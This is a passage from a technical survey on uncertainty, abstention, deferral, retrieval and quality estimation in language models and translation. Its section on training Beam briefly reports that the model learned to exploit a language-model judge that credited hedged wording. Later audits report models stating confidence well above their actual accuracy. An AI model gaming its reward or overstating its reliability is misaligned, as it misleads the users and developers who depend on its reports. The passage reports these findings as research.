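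Ravikumar accepts one objection to this argument, that a test's scoring rule affects training directly only if developers also train on the test's questions. Otherwise it influences which models they choose to release. Developers can also reward declining in their own training, however public tests are scored, and some already do. The argument is therefore stronger as an explanation of why models guess than as a claim that changing how tests are scored would stop them.

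Stating the threshold in a prompt may not help much either. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026) tested this with InternVL3.5 30B, an open model that handles images and text, on questions about information it had been given earlier. In one version, a right answer earned 3 points, an error lost 1, and the prompt set a threshold of 25%. In the other, a right answer earned 1 point, an error lost 4, and the threshold was 80%. The model answered all 644 questions in the first version and 99.8% of them in the second. Since it was right 82% of the time, answering everything still earned a positive score in the stricter version. But unless it was equally confident in every answer, it should have declined more of the doubtful questions. This is only one model, and others may follow such instructions better.

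Ravikumar also draws on a theorem that Bastounis and others proved in 2024. It shows that a system that always answers and treats differently worded versions of a problem consistently must give wrong answers infinitely often on some classes of problems, including one in basic arithmetic, unless it can in effect answer "I don't know". The theorem doesn't show that scoreboards cause guessing, and Ravikumar doesn't claim that current language models meet its conditions. The ability to decline turns some wrong answers into no answer, but it doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

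### Training a model to decline

The AI company Reflection trained Beam, an open model with about 500 billion parameters, to decline questions when it didn't know the answer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls this "knowledge calibration". A program generated short factual questions from documents in Beam's pretraining data. Beam rarely declined at first, so Reflection began by training it on examples, about two thirds of them refusals and one third correct answers. Reflection took these examples from an earlier version of Beam, which it sampled 16 times per question at each of six levels of reasoning effort. The refusals were for questions that this version never answered correctly, so they roughly matched what Beam didn't know.

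Reflection then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. The average reward for answering is *p*, the probability of being correct, so answering is better than declining only when *p* is above 0.5, the same threshold as in AA-Omniscience. The model learns nothing from a question if all the sampled responses get the same reward, so Reflection kept questions with mixed results. The model learns to decline when the samples include refusals and wrong answers, and to answer when they include refusals and correct answers.

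An earlier reward had five levels and gave partial credit for cautious wording. A language model judged confidence from that wording, and Beam learned to exploit this. The final reward counts hedged answers as refusals and penalises replies that list several answers.

During training, the rate of confident errors fell while accuracy on questions whose answers Beam knew stayed roughly stable. Training also reduced the harm from longer reasoning. Before training, Beam gave wrong answers at high reasoning effort to 41% of the questions it had declined at low effort, compared with 12% after training. Beam scored 10.8 on the public questions in the first version of AA-Omniscience, while GLM 5.3, another open model, scored 22.6. According to the report, a single score can hide whether a model guesses too much or declines too much, but its results table gives only that score.

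This reward fixes the threshold at 0.5, so a user who requires 90% certainty still needs a separate confidence estimate, such as the one a model learns to state under RLCR.

Beam learned to decline when it lacked a fact. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) addresses questions that nobody could answer because information is missing. Its main training example asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but gives the price per minute only for the time after the sixteenth minute. Even when Qwen3-4B, a small open model, noted in its reasoning that a question lacked information, it invented an answer more than 40% of the time.

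Their method uses two copies of the same model. One, the teacher, stays fixed and receives an instruction to answer if the question is answerable and decline otherwise. The other, the student, gets only the question and writes its own responses. At each position *t*, training compares the student's next-token probabilities π with the teacher's probabilities π₀, which also depend on the instruction *c*:

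$$D_t = \sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\ln\frac{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(v \mid c, x, y_{<t})}$$

Here *v* is a possible next token, *x* is the question and subscripted *y* is the text so far. Training reduces the average of this difference over the response, so the student learns to behave as if it had received the instruction. Nobody has to supply a correct answer or label the question as unanswerable. Li and Gu trained on the payphone question alone for ten updates, each using 32 sampled responses.

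The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on 744 test questions in mathematics, history and science. The larger training set contains 1,125 questions, both answerable and unanswerable.

| Method | Answerable: correct | Unanswerable: declined | Answerable: wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% |
| Training on the larger set | 90.0% | 76.7% | 0.9% |
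| Training on the payphone question | 87.1% | 86.1% | 3.2% |

When Li and Gu added the missing price to the payphone question and trained on that version, the improvement disappeared. Two other unanswerable questions gave almost no improvement, and another two made the model decline nearly 7% of the answerable test questions.

Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how many of users' questions are unanswerable. Training on the payphone question lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 3.5 percentage points and raised correct refusals on unanswerable ones by 39.1 points. If every mistake counts equally, the trained model does better than the unchanged one only when more than 3.5/(3.5 + 39.1), or about 8%, of questions are unanswerable. It does better than putting the instruction in the prompt only when that share is above about 22%. More than half of the test questions were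 unanswerable, so the overall result favours caution more than ordinary use might.

### Passing questions to a larger model

Declining leaves the user without an answer, but a system can often pass the question on. A model cascade tries a small model first and sends a question to a larger one only if the small model's confidence is below a threshold. If the small model costs 1 unit per question, the large one costs 10, and 30% of questions go on to the large one, the average cost is

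$$1 + 0.3 \times 10 = 4$$

Sending every question straight to the large model would cost 10. The cascade saves money as long as it passes on fewer than 90% of the questions, but it may be less accurate. If the small model answers 70% of the questions and is right on 95% of them, and the large model is right on 80% of the rest, overall accuracy is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 80% = 90.5%. If the large model would be right on 98% of the questions the small model answers, using it for everything would give 92.6%. The cascade would then be about two percentage points less accurate and cost 60% less.

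The uncertainty estimate must also take little compute. If it requires ten samples from the small model instead of one, the average compute per question rises from 4 to 13 units, which is more than the large model uses alone. A single-pass score or a probe avoids this. A cascade can't correct errors that the small model makes with high confidence, because those questions never reach the large model.

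A small model that reliably declines questions it can't answer can be a better first stage than a slightly more accurate one that guesses. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about sending questions to outside tools. In their 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of the questions correctly, but it gave wrong answers to only 26% of the questions it didn't get right.

It is better to pass a question from a small model to a large one when the expected gain in accuracy, multiplied by the value of a right answer, exceeds the extra cost than to do so whenever the small model's confidence is low. If the small model has a 30% chance of being right and the large one has 32%, passing the question on adds only 2 percentage points. If the chances are 60% and 95%, it adds 35 points for the same extra cost, although the small model is more confident. This rule requires an estimate of the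 large model's chances, which developers can obtain by running both models on the same labelled questions.

### Handing over to people

The same reasoning applies when the second stage is a person, such as a doctor or a translator. The rejection curve that Malinin and Gales used assumes an infallible expert, but real reviewers make mistakes and take time. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3, and declining scores 0. If a reviewer is right 95% of the time and each review deducts 0.2 points, handing over a question is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. Answering is worth 4*p* − 3 points, where *p* is the probability that the system's answer is correct, so the system should answer only when *p* is at least 0.9. Without the reviewer, the threshold would be 0.75. If the reviewer were right only 75% of the time, handing over would be worth −0.2 points, and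 declining would be better.

A reviewer's accuracy also varies between cases. Learned deferral, which David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed in 2018, trains a system to take this into account. In a version by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag (2020), a classifier has one extra output, "defer". The training data contain the correct label *y* and the label *m* that a person gave. If *q* denotes the classifier's output probabilities, the loss for one example is

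$$-\ln q_y - \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\ln q_{\text{defer}}$$

The first term rewards the correct label, and the second rewards deferring, but only on examples that the person got right. With enough data, the output for each label becomes proportional to that label's true probability, and the output for "defer" becomes proportional to the person's chance of being right. Suppose two labels have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the person is right 80% of the time on such cases. The outputs are 0.39 and 0.17 for the labels and 0.44 for "defer", so the system defers. If the person were right only 60% of the time, the system would choose the first label instead.

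This loss includes no penalty for using the person's time and no limit on it. Suppose that reviewers can check only 100 cases a day, and the system receives 200 cases of each of two kinds. On the first kind, the model is right 50% of the time and the reviewers 55%. On the second, the model is right 70% of the time and the reviewers 95%. Sending reviewers the 100 cases on which the model is least confident, all of the first kind, adds five correct answers on average. Sending 100 of the second kind adds 25. When reviewers' time is short, the system should rank cases by how much a review would improve accuracy rather than by the model's confidence.

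A fixed threshold can also send reviewers too much work. If it normally sends them 100 of 1,000 daily cases, and they can review only 100 a day, a day with twice as many doubtful cases leaves 100 waiting. The operator then has to choose whether the system declines those cases, answers them at a higher risk or delays them. Rushing the reviews could make them less accurate, which would make the original threshold wrong.

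## Looking up, asking and thinking longer

Instead of declining a question or passing it on, a system can sometimes reduce its uncertainty by looking up a missing fact, asking what an ambiguous request means or working longer on a hard problem. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a general shift in research from using uncertainty to judge finished answers to using it to control what a model does next.

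### Searching when confidence falls

In retrieval, a search engine finds passages that may help with a question, and the model reads them before it answers. Searching every time adds delay, and an irrelevant passage can make the model get a question wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced FLARE, which searches only when the model's confidence falls.

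In FLARE, the model first drafts its next sentence without searching. If every token in the draft has a probability above a threshold, the system keeps the sentence. Otherwise it searches, adds the passages it finds to the prompt and has the model rewrite the sentence. The system bases its search query on the draft. Suppose the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, and the university's name has a low probability. Searching for the whole sentence could bring up pages about the wrong university, so FLARE removes the low-probability words or turns them into a question about which university Biden attended.

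On questions that combine facts from two Wikipedia articles, a GPT-3.5 model answered 28.2% correctly without searching, 39.4% with one search at the start and 51.0% with FLARE. On yes-or-no common-sense questions, accuracy dropped once the system ran searches for more than half of the sentences it wrote. FLARE gave no significant gains in writing short dialogue replies or long explanations.

Later comparisons were less favourable. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Most were ordinary uncertainty scores, computed on an answer the model gave without searching. A small classifier used the score to decide whether the model should search once and answer again. The table gives the share of correct answers, followed by the average number of searches per question. DRAGIN is a later method similar to FLARE that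 ignores common words such as "of".

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Two-article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6%, 0 | 63.6%, 0 | 31.8%, 0 |
| Always search once | 49.6%, 1 | 61.0%, 1 | 37.4%, 1 |
| FLARE | 45.0%, 2.07 | 64.8%, 1.39 | 42.4%, 2.85 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0%, 2.24 | 66.6%, 2.06 | 45.6%, 2.92 |
| Similarity of sampled answers | 51.2%, 0.58 | 64.6%, 0.22 | 37.6%, 0.97 |
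| Highest token entropy | 50.6%, 0.73 | 65.0%, 0.22 | 37.6%, 0.95 |

Each set has only 500 questions, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little, but the differences in the number of searches are large. On the first two sets, the simple scores did about as well as the complex methods with far fewer searches. On questions that need two articles, the simple scores triggered a search almost every time, but a single search often can't find both facts. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) also reports that uncertainty scores were the most useful signals on trivia, while the type of question and the relevance of the passages became more important on complex questions.

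The study counts model calls as one plus the number of searches. This seems to leave out the extra samples drawn by methods that compare sampled answers, and so to understate how many calls those methods make.

### When a search is worth its cost

A selective method should also beat a system that retrieves passages for the same number of randomly chosen questions. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) made this comparison with two Qwen3 models in *Know Before You Fetch*. When they allowed an average of half a passage per question, giving passages to the half of the questions on which the model was least confident raised accuracy by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points over random choice or never searching. When they allowed more passages, selection helped substantially only if the system searched a large Wikipedia index, where passages often led the model to replace right answers with wrong ones.

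A short argument explains why. Call a wrong answer that the passages correct a rescue, and a right answer that they spoil a harm. A perfect chooser would be right whenever either answer is right. Its accuracy is therefore that of never searching plus the rescue rate, and also that of always searching plus the harm rate. It beats the better of these two fixed policies by

$$\min(\text{rescue rate},\ \text{harm rate})$$

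When Qwen3-8B answered trivia questions, adding five passages from the Wikipedia index changed 14.7% of answers from wrong to right and 13.2% from right to wrong. Choosing perfectly when to search could therefore gain 13.2 points over always searching. With small collections of passages that usually contained the answer, the rates were 33.7% and 3.7%, so always searching was almost as good as choosing perfectly.

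Confidence predicted fairly well which questions a first passage would help, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.74. It was little better than chance at predicting whether five passages would be better than one. The system also has to answer without searching before it can measure confidence, which took nearly as long as answering with one passage. Once Dong and colleagues included that time, the gains remained in only three of seven settings, all with the Wikipedia index.

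Better calibration doesn't solve the problem, because a low chance of being right doesn't show whether another search would help. In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, Chhikara (2026) recorded each model's answer and stated confidence after zero to three searches. The study then used these records to test a rule under which the model answers if its confidence is at least 0.7 and otherwise searches again, up to three times. It tested the rule first with the original confidence and then with confidence recalibrated by isotonic regression. The table gives the results for GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

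| Questions and rule | Share answered | Correct when answered | Correct overall | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, original confidence | 99.6% | 70.9% | 70.7% | 0.44 |
| HotpotQA, corrected confidence | 88.5% | 89.0% | 78.7% | 1.43 |
| HotpotQA, always three searches | 100% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 3 |
| MuSiQue, original confidence | 91.4% | 49.9% | 45.6% | 1.16 |
| MuSiQue, corrected confidence | 36.0% | 80.3% | 28.9% | 2.59 |
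| MuSiQue, always three searches | 100% | 61.7% | 61.7% | 3 |

With corrected confidence, the system made fewer errors, but on MuSiQue it did most of the searching and then left 64% of the questions unanswered. One cause is that Chhikara fitted the correction on answers given before any search. The correction improved calibration after one or two searches, but after three it made calibration worse for all three models tested. A stated confidence of 80% probably means something different once a model has read the relevant passages. The searches were also artificial, since each revealed a fixed batch of passages and the full set included the ones needed for the answer.

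A more direct approach is to measure the passages' effect. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) does this for search agents by comparing the average token probability of an intermediate conclusion with and without the retrieved evidence. Irrelevant or contradictory evidence can add uncertainty, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* warns that standard uncertainty estimates may not rise when the evidence conflicts with the answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models may treat unanswerable questions as a sign that they haven't searched enough.

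### Asking the user

Searching doesn't help when a question is ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?" when it could refer to any of three films. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, mostly from 2023 to 2025, on a mixture of clear and ambiguous questions. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly labelled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions instead, even the models that requested clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Supplying retrieved passages lowered this rate further. The gap between recognising ambiguity and requesting clarification is smaller than these figures suggest, however, because many models also labelled clear questions ambiguous.

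A system can instead check for ambiguity before the model answers. *Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, January 2026) applied this to medical questions such as "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?", which leaves out the patient's history and the kind of pain. The researchers used a language model to make clear examination questions vague, mostly by removing details. They then trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of each question to distinguish the vague versions from the clear ones. If the probe's score is above 0.5, the system asks for more information.

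The probe separated vague from clear questions with AUROCs of 0.89 to 1.00 on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Asking for clarification raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points on average. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set, accuracy rose from 48.6% to 59.4%.

These results probably overstate the benefit. A probe that is almost perfect may have learned to recognise the rewriting model's style. The researchers also simulated the user's reply by replacing each flagged question with its original version, so the reply was always ideal. The accuracy test contained only vague questions, so a system that asked for clarification every time would have done at least as well. In real use, needless questions waste time, and patients may not know the missing details.

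Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used prediction sets to decide when a robot should ask. In their example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. Their system, KnowNo, works in four steps:

1. A language model proposes four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
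2. The model chooses among the five letters, which gives each option a probability.
3. Conformal prediction keeps every option above a threshold calibrated on earlier tasks.
4. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

If the threshold is 0.15 and the plastic and metal bowls have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, both stay in the set and the robot asks which to use. If the probabilities were 0.90 and 0.05, it would act without asking. Provided that the person always chooses correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen action, the robot fails only when the set leaves out the correct action, so the limit on that error is also a limit on failed tasks. KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods it was compared with.

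### Thinking longer

For a hard problem, a system can have the model write several lines of reasoning, called traces, and vote on the answer. In a confidence-weighted vote, each trace *i* adds a weight *w* to its answer *a*, and the answer with the largest total wins:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i=a} w_i$$

The choice of weight can change which answer wins. Suppose a problem has two possible answers. Three traces, each with a confidence of 0.6, choose one, and a single trace with a confidence of 0.9 chooses the other. Adding up the confidences favors the majority's answer, 1.8 to 0.9. But if the traces are independent and the confidences are calibrated, the best weight is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is a trace's confidence. The single trace's answer then wins, 2.20 to 1.22, and has a 73% chance of being right.

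Traces from one model are not independent, and a mistake that most of them share will win the vote, so more computation can lower accuracy. On a problem with only one plausible wrong answer, a vote over nine independent traces raises accuracy to 73% if each trace is right 60% of the time, but lowers it to 27% if each is right 40% of the time.

Early stopping reduces the computation needed for voting. If the first six of ten planned traces give the same answer in an unweighted vote, the other four can't change the result, so the system can skip them and generate 40% fewer traces. A system can also abandon a trace partway through if the model's confidence in the reasoning is low.

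In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Yichao Fu and colleagues (2025) run a few traces to the end, use them to set a threshold, and stop later traces when the model's confidence over a stretch of tokens falls below it. For example, a system might plan 32 traces of 10,000 tokens each, complete the first eight, stop 18 of the others after 3,000 tokens, and complete the remaining six. It would generate 194,000 tokens instead of 320,000, a reduction of 39%. Fu and colleagues report reductions of up to 84.7%. The method can discard a trace that would have recovered from a difficult passage, and it keeps wrong traces when the model's confidence stays high.

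### Errors over many steps

An agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, such as searching, reading files and running programs. If each step is right 95% of the time, the steps are independent and one error ruins the task, the chance of completing ten steps is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

To reach 90%, each step would have to be right about 99% of the time.

Real steps are not independent. Suppose an agent does 10-step tasks, half of them easy, with no errors, and half hard, with 90% of steps right. The average step is right 95% of the time, but the agent completes 67% of tasks. With the same average, it would complete 95% of tasks if all the errors fell in 5% of them, and only 50% if no task had more than one error. An agent that notices and corrects its errors can do better than any of these figures, and one that makes an early mistake can do worse than its single-step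 accuracy suggests if that mistake leads to errors in every later step.

The product is still correct when the steps are not independent, if each factor is the chance that a step is right given that all earlier steps were right. An agent looking for the birthplace of a film's director might identify the director with a confidence of 0.7 and then find that person's birthplace with a confidence of 0.95. The 0.95 applies only if the agent has the right director. The confidence in the final answer should be about 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.67, plus the small chance that the agent picked the wrong director but the real one was born in the same place. A system that reports only the confidence of its last step would give 0.95.

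KnowNo handles tasks with several steps by calibrating on whole tasks. For each calibration task, it records the lowest probability that the planner gave to the correct action at any step. If the correct actions in a three-step task had probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, it records 0.3. The threshold comes from these lowest values, so a 90% guarantee means that in at least 90% of new tasks, every step's set contains the correct action. The calibration tasks follow the correct path throughout, and the robot stays on that path too because the person corrects it whenever the set has more than one option. *CoFineLLM* (2025) also uses the worst step to represent the whole mission. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead tests each threshold for asking on complete runs and counts the tasks that fail, so the count includes the effect of early actions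 on later ones.

A more cautious agent asks for help more often. *ENCP* (2026) tested a navigation agent that reached its goal 71.2% of the time without help. Its success rate rose to 76.9% when it asked for help on 6.4% of its decisions, and to 91.1% when it asked on 32.3%. The helper was a simulator that knew the route and never made a mistake.

### Fabricated evidence and confident errors

Agents usually see far more information than a bare question, and the extra information can change how they act even when it tells them nothing useful. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked twelve models questions that nobody could answer reliably, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The models could give a probability, search the web or decline. They gave a probability in 6.5% of cases when shown only the question and in 54.0% when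 also shown a full panel of market indicators. The average distance of their probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

In a second experiment, the models answered 24.5% of the time with a short panel, 37.6% with a full panel of real data, and 36.8% with a full panel in which every number was false. The increase came mainly from three Claude models. Of the other models, four never answered, three nearly always did, and the panel had only a weak effect on two.

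The study counts any answer as "commitment", even a probability of 52%, which arguably expresses the uncertainty well. When Aggarwal counted only probabilities at least 15 points from 50%, the commitment rate fell from 54.0% to 7.5%. The models could also recognise unanswerable questions when told to look for them. Asking them to first classify whether the question was answerable reduced commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%.

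The September 2026 audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on 41 questions that could be answered from a folder of invented financial documents, asking each model every question three times. With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6-sol always stated at least 90% confidence. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but it was right 82.9% of the time. With irrelevant documents added, its answers with at least 90% confidence averaged 98.4% confidence and were right 81.4% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated. Its answers in the same range averaged 94.5% confidence and 94.8% accuracy with only the relevant documents, and 93.5% confidence and 88.9% accuracy with irrelevant documents added.

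GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy also fell with the number of linked look-ups a question was designed to need, from 100% for two to 67% for five. A fixed success rate per look-up can't explain both figures, although only seven questions were designed to need five. The model gave nearly every answer the same high confidence, so a user could not use that confidence to tell which answers to the questions with more look-ups were wrong.

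The grading probably made the models look more overconfident than they were. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". Across all six models, when irrelevant documents were present, 72% of wrong answers came with a stated confidence of at least 80%, but this fell to about half under a provisional regrading. Under both gradings, the models tended to get the same questions wrong, so asking a second company's model is only a partly independent check.

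## Translation, medicine and data selection

Quality estimation helps people who publish machine translations decide which ones a human editor should check first. It predicts how good a translation is from the original text and the translation, without a human translation (a reference) to compare it with. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, give an example in which the Italian for "We don't speak Italian" is translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" and gets a score of 25%.

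Translations are rarely just right or wrong, so researchers usually compare the scores with human ratings from 0 to 100. A common measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if scores and ratings rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

### Scores from the translation model itself

*Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a translation model's own probabilities could predict the quality of its translations. Professional translators rated the model's translations of Wikipedia sentences in six language pairs. The simplest score was the average log probability of the translation's tokens. A second score was the mean of this average over 30 runs with Monte Carlo dropout. Another method used dropout to translate each sentence 30 times and measured how similar the translations were.

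The table gives the correlation of each score with the human ratings. The trained estimator learned from 7,000 rated translations per language pair, while the other scores needed no ratings.

| Language pair | Average human rating | Token probabilities | Token probabilities with dropout | Similarity of dropout translations | Trained estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala to English | 51 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
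| Nepali to English | 38 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Estonian to English | 64 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Romanian to English | 69 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| English to German | 85 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| English to Chinese | 67 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Dropout improved the probabilities for every language pair. One Estonian sentence, about fishing for Nile perch in Lake Tanganyika, was mistranslated as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri." With dropout on, one version had a bullet instead of the thread, and another was about a chicken and a coffin. A good translation of a different sentence hardly changed with dropout on.

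Half of the German translations had ratings between 81 and 93, which left little variation to predict, so the low correlations for German don't necessarily mean that the scores were worse. But even the correlation of 0.69 for Romanian accounts for less than half of the variation in the ratings (0.69² is 0.48).

Averaging also hides the most serious errors. The translations of two Estonian sentences had almost the same average log probability, −0.50 and −0.48, but human ratings of 62 and 1. In the translation rated 1, the model gave high probabilities to the common grammatical words and low probabilities to the words that carried the meaning.

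Fomicheva and colleagues also compared ordinary Estonian test sentences with 500 that were very unlike the training data. The average log probability barely changed, from −0.440 to −0.445, but with dropout it fell from −0.592 to −0.685. They didn't measure whether the fall in confidence matched the fall in quality.

### Trained estimators and language models as judges

These scores require access to the translation model, but a trained estimator works with any translation because it needs only the source text and the translation. COMETKiwi, a widely used estimator from 2022, is a language model fine-tuned on human ratings. More recently, researchers have prompted large language models to give a score.

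Lavie and colleagues compared these methods in the annual test at the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). They measured how well each method ranked whole translation systems, and how well it ranked different translations of the same passage. The table gives averages for 14 language pairs. ChrF counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation, so it isn't a quality estimator.

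| Method | Input | Ranking systems | Ranking translations of one passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Translation and reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| GPT-4.1 | Original and translation | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| GEMBA-v2 (prompts GPT-4.1 mini) | Original and translation | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| COMETKiwi | Original and translation | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-cand | Translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |

GPT-4.1 was among the best at ranking systems but poor on single passages. Both can be true because random errors partly cancel when averaged. If a method's error on each passage is random, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the error in its average over 100 passages has a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. Someone can therefore rely on that average to choose which system to buy, even though the score for a particular passage is too inaccurate for deciding whether to edit it.

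Sentinel-cand is deliberately designed to work without the original text, so it can't check whether a fluent translation has the right meaning. It still ranked translations of the same passage slightly better than GPT-4.1 did. Lavie and colleagues suspect that the unusually difficult, paragraph-length passages and the wide range of languages contributed to the odd results.

In the 2026 results, language models now lead on both single passages and systems. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent's Hunyuan team, 2026) reproduces official figures for eight translation directions. Gemini 3.6 Flash, working without a reference, scored 0.736 on single passages and 0.924 on systems, compared with 0.601 and 0.890 for chrF and 0.426 and 0.724 for COMETKiwi. These numbers can't be compared with those from 2025 because the organisers changed the measure for single passages.

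Human ratings are themselves uncertain. For *Hy-MT3*, ten annotators majoring in English scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, and their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. When they compared two translations of the same text, they agreed with an expert-revised ranking only 54.7% of the time on average, while an automatic judge agreed with it 59.9% of the time. The *Hy-MT3* report also stresses that the judge's scores varied by only 3.3 points over ten runs. But this compares repeated runs of one judge with ratings from ten different people, and the judge can make the same mistake in every run.

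### Picking the best of several translations

A system can generate several translations and keep the one with the highest estimated quality. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) used this method to build substitute references for the 2026 WMT test, including for ten language pairs that had no human references. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, using 26 combinations of model and prompt. Three quality estimators scored every candidate, an automatic selector chose one per document, and GPT-5.5 edited the chosen translation where needed.

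The team received human ratings only after it had finished. The ratings matched those of the strongest systems in the test when the selector had kept a frontier model's translation, and were up to 17 points lower when it hadn't. The estimators had therefore sometimes led the selector to reject a better translation.

Choosing the highest score also favours translations that the estimator overrates. Suppose 26 candidates all have a true quality of 80, and the estimator's errors are random with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will be about 90 on average. This overestimate grows with the number of candidates.

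The same effect can distort published rankings. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic scores may favour systems that use quality estimation to choose their outputs. The official ranking is based on human evaluation. Checking whether an estimator helped a system choose better translations therefore requires a different evaluation method.

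### Which translations can skip the editor

The most common approach is to deliver a translation unedited if its estimated quality is above a threshold, and to have an editor correct the rest. Szoc, Vanallemeersch and Depraetere (2021) point out that this saves time and money but can lower quality, because the estimates are sometimes wrong.

In a new task from WMT (2026), systems have to identify translations that need no correction. A translation counts as free of errors if its human score is at least 85 and the annotators marked no errors in it. The main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

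$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here *TP* is the number of error-free translations that the system passes, and *FP* is the number of faulty ones it passes. *TN* is the number of faulty translations it sends to an editor, and *FN* is the number of error-free ones it sends. Suppose 300 of 1,000 translations are error-free, and the system passes 250, of which 200 are error-free. Its coefficient is then 0.63. A system that sends everything to an editor would classify 70% of the translations correctly, but its coefficient counts as 0.

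In the same example, a publisher would edit 25% fewer translations but publish 50 faulty ones, one in five of those left unedited. That error rate may be acceptable for product reviews but not for a medicine leaflet, so the publisher has to set the threshold according to how much harm an error would do, even if another threshold gives a better coefficient.

A threshold can also stop working when the method of human rating changes. In the 2026 test, annotators compared several translations at once for the first time, and WMT warns against reusing thresholds from other rating schemes. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, prepared for this by choosing a prompt that worked well over a wide range of thresholds, rather than one that did better at its best threshold but worked well over a narrower range. They kept costs low by using GPT-5.4 without reasoning and asking only for a score.

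Estimates for individual words could show an editor where to look, but it is not clear how much this helps. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) ran a study with 42 professional translators. In the main part, 24 of them corrected translations from English into Italian or Dutch. One group saw no highlights. The others saw highlights based on a trained estimator, a dropout-based score from the translation model, or changes that at least two of three earlier editors had made.

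None of the highlights made editing consistently faster, not even those based on human corrections. Highlights sped up work into Italian but had little effect for Dutch. On biomedical texts, two thirds of the translators given highlights worked up to twice as slowly with them as without them, while on social media posts the same proportion worked up to three times as fast with them. With only three translators per type of highlight in each language, differences between individuals could easily hide a modest benefit. But better estimates alone may not save much time, since an editor still has to read the whole text.

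### Handing medical questions to a clinician

Medical studies usually test uncertainty estimates by letting a model answer only when its confidence is high and measuring its accuracy on those questions. Karan Singhal and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), using multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Their model, Flan-PaLM, answered 67.6% of all the questions correctly. They then measured its confidence on each question by how much its sampled answers agreed. When the model declined the 45% of questions with the least agreement, its accuracy on the rest was 82.5%.

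Based on these figures, the model would have answered about 49% of the declined questions correctly, so passing them to a clinician helps only if the clinician does better than that. An error rate of 17.5% is far too high for unsupervised use. Current models make many fewer mistakes on such questions, which leaves fewer for a confidence rule to catch. The test used stored exam questions, with no patients and no clinicians to take over the declined ones.

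Extracting facts from patient records is a more natural use, because a clinician or clerk can check the doubtful cases against the record. The main danger is that a confidence threshold chosen at one hospital fails at another. Suppose a model reads 1,000 records at each of two hospitals. At both, 800 of its answers are above the threshold and are accepted, and staff check the other 200. At the first hospital, 2% of the accepted answers are wrong, which is 16 errors. At the second, doctors use different abbreviations, and the model misreads them with the same high confidence, so 8% are wrong, which is 64 errors.

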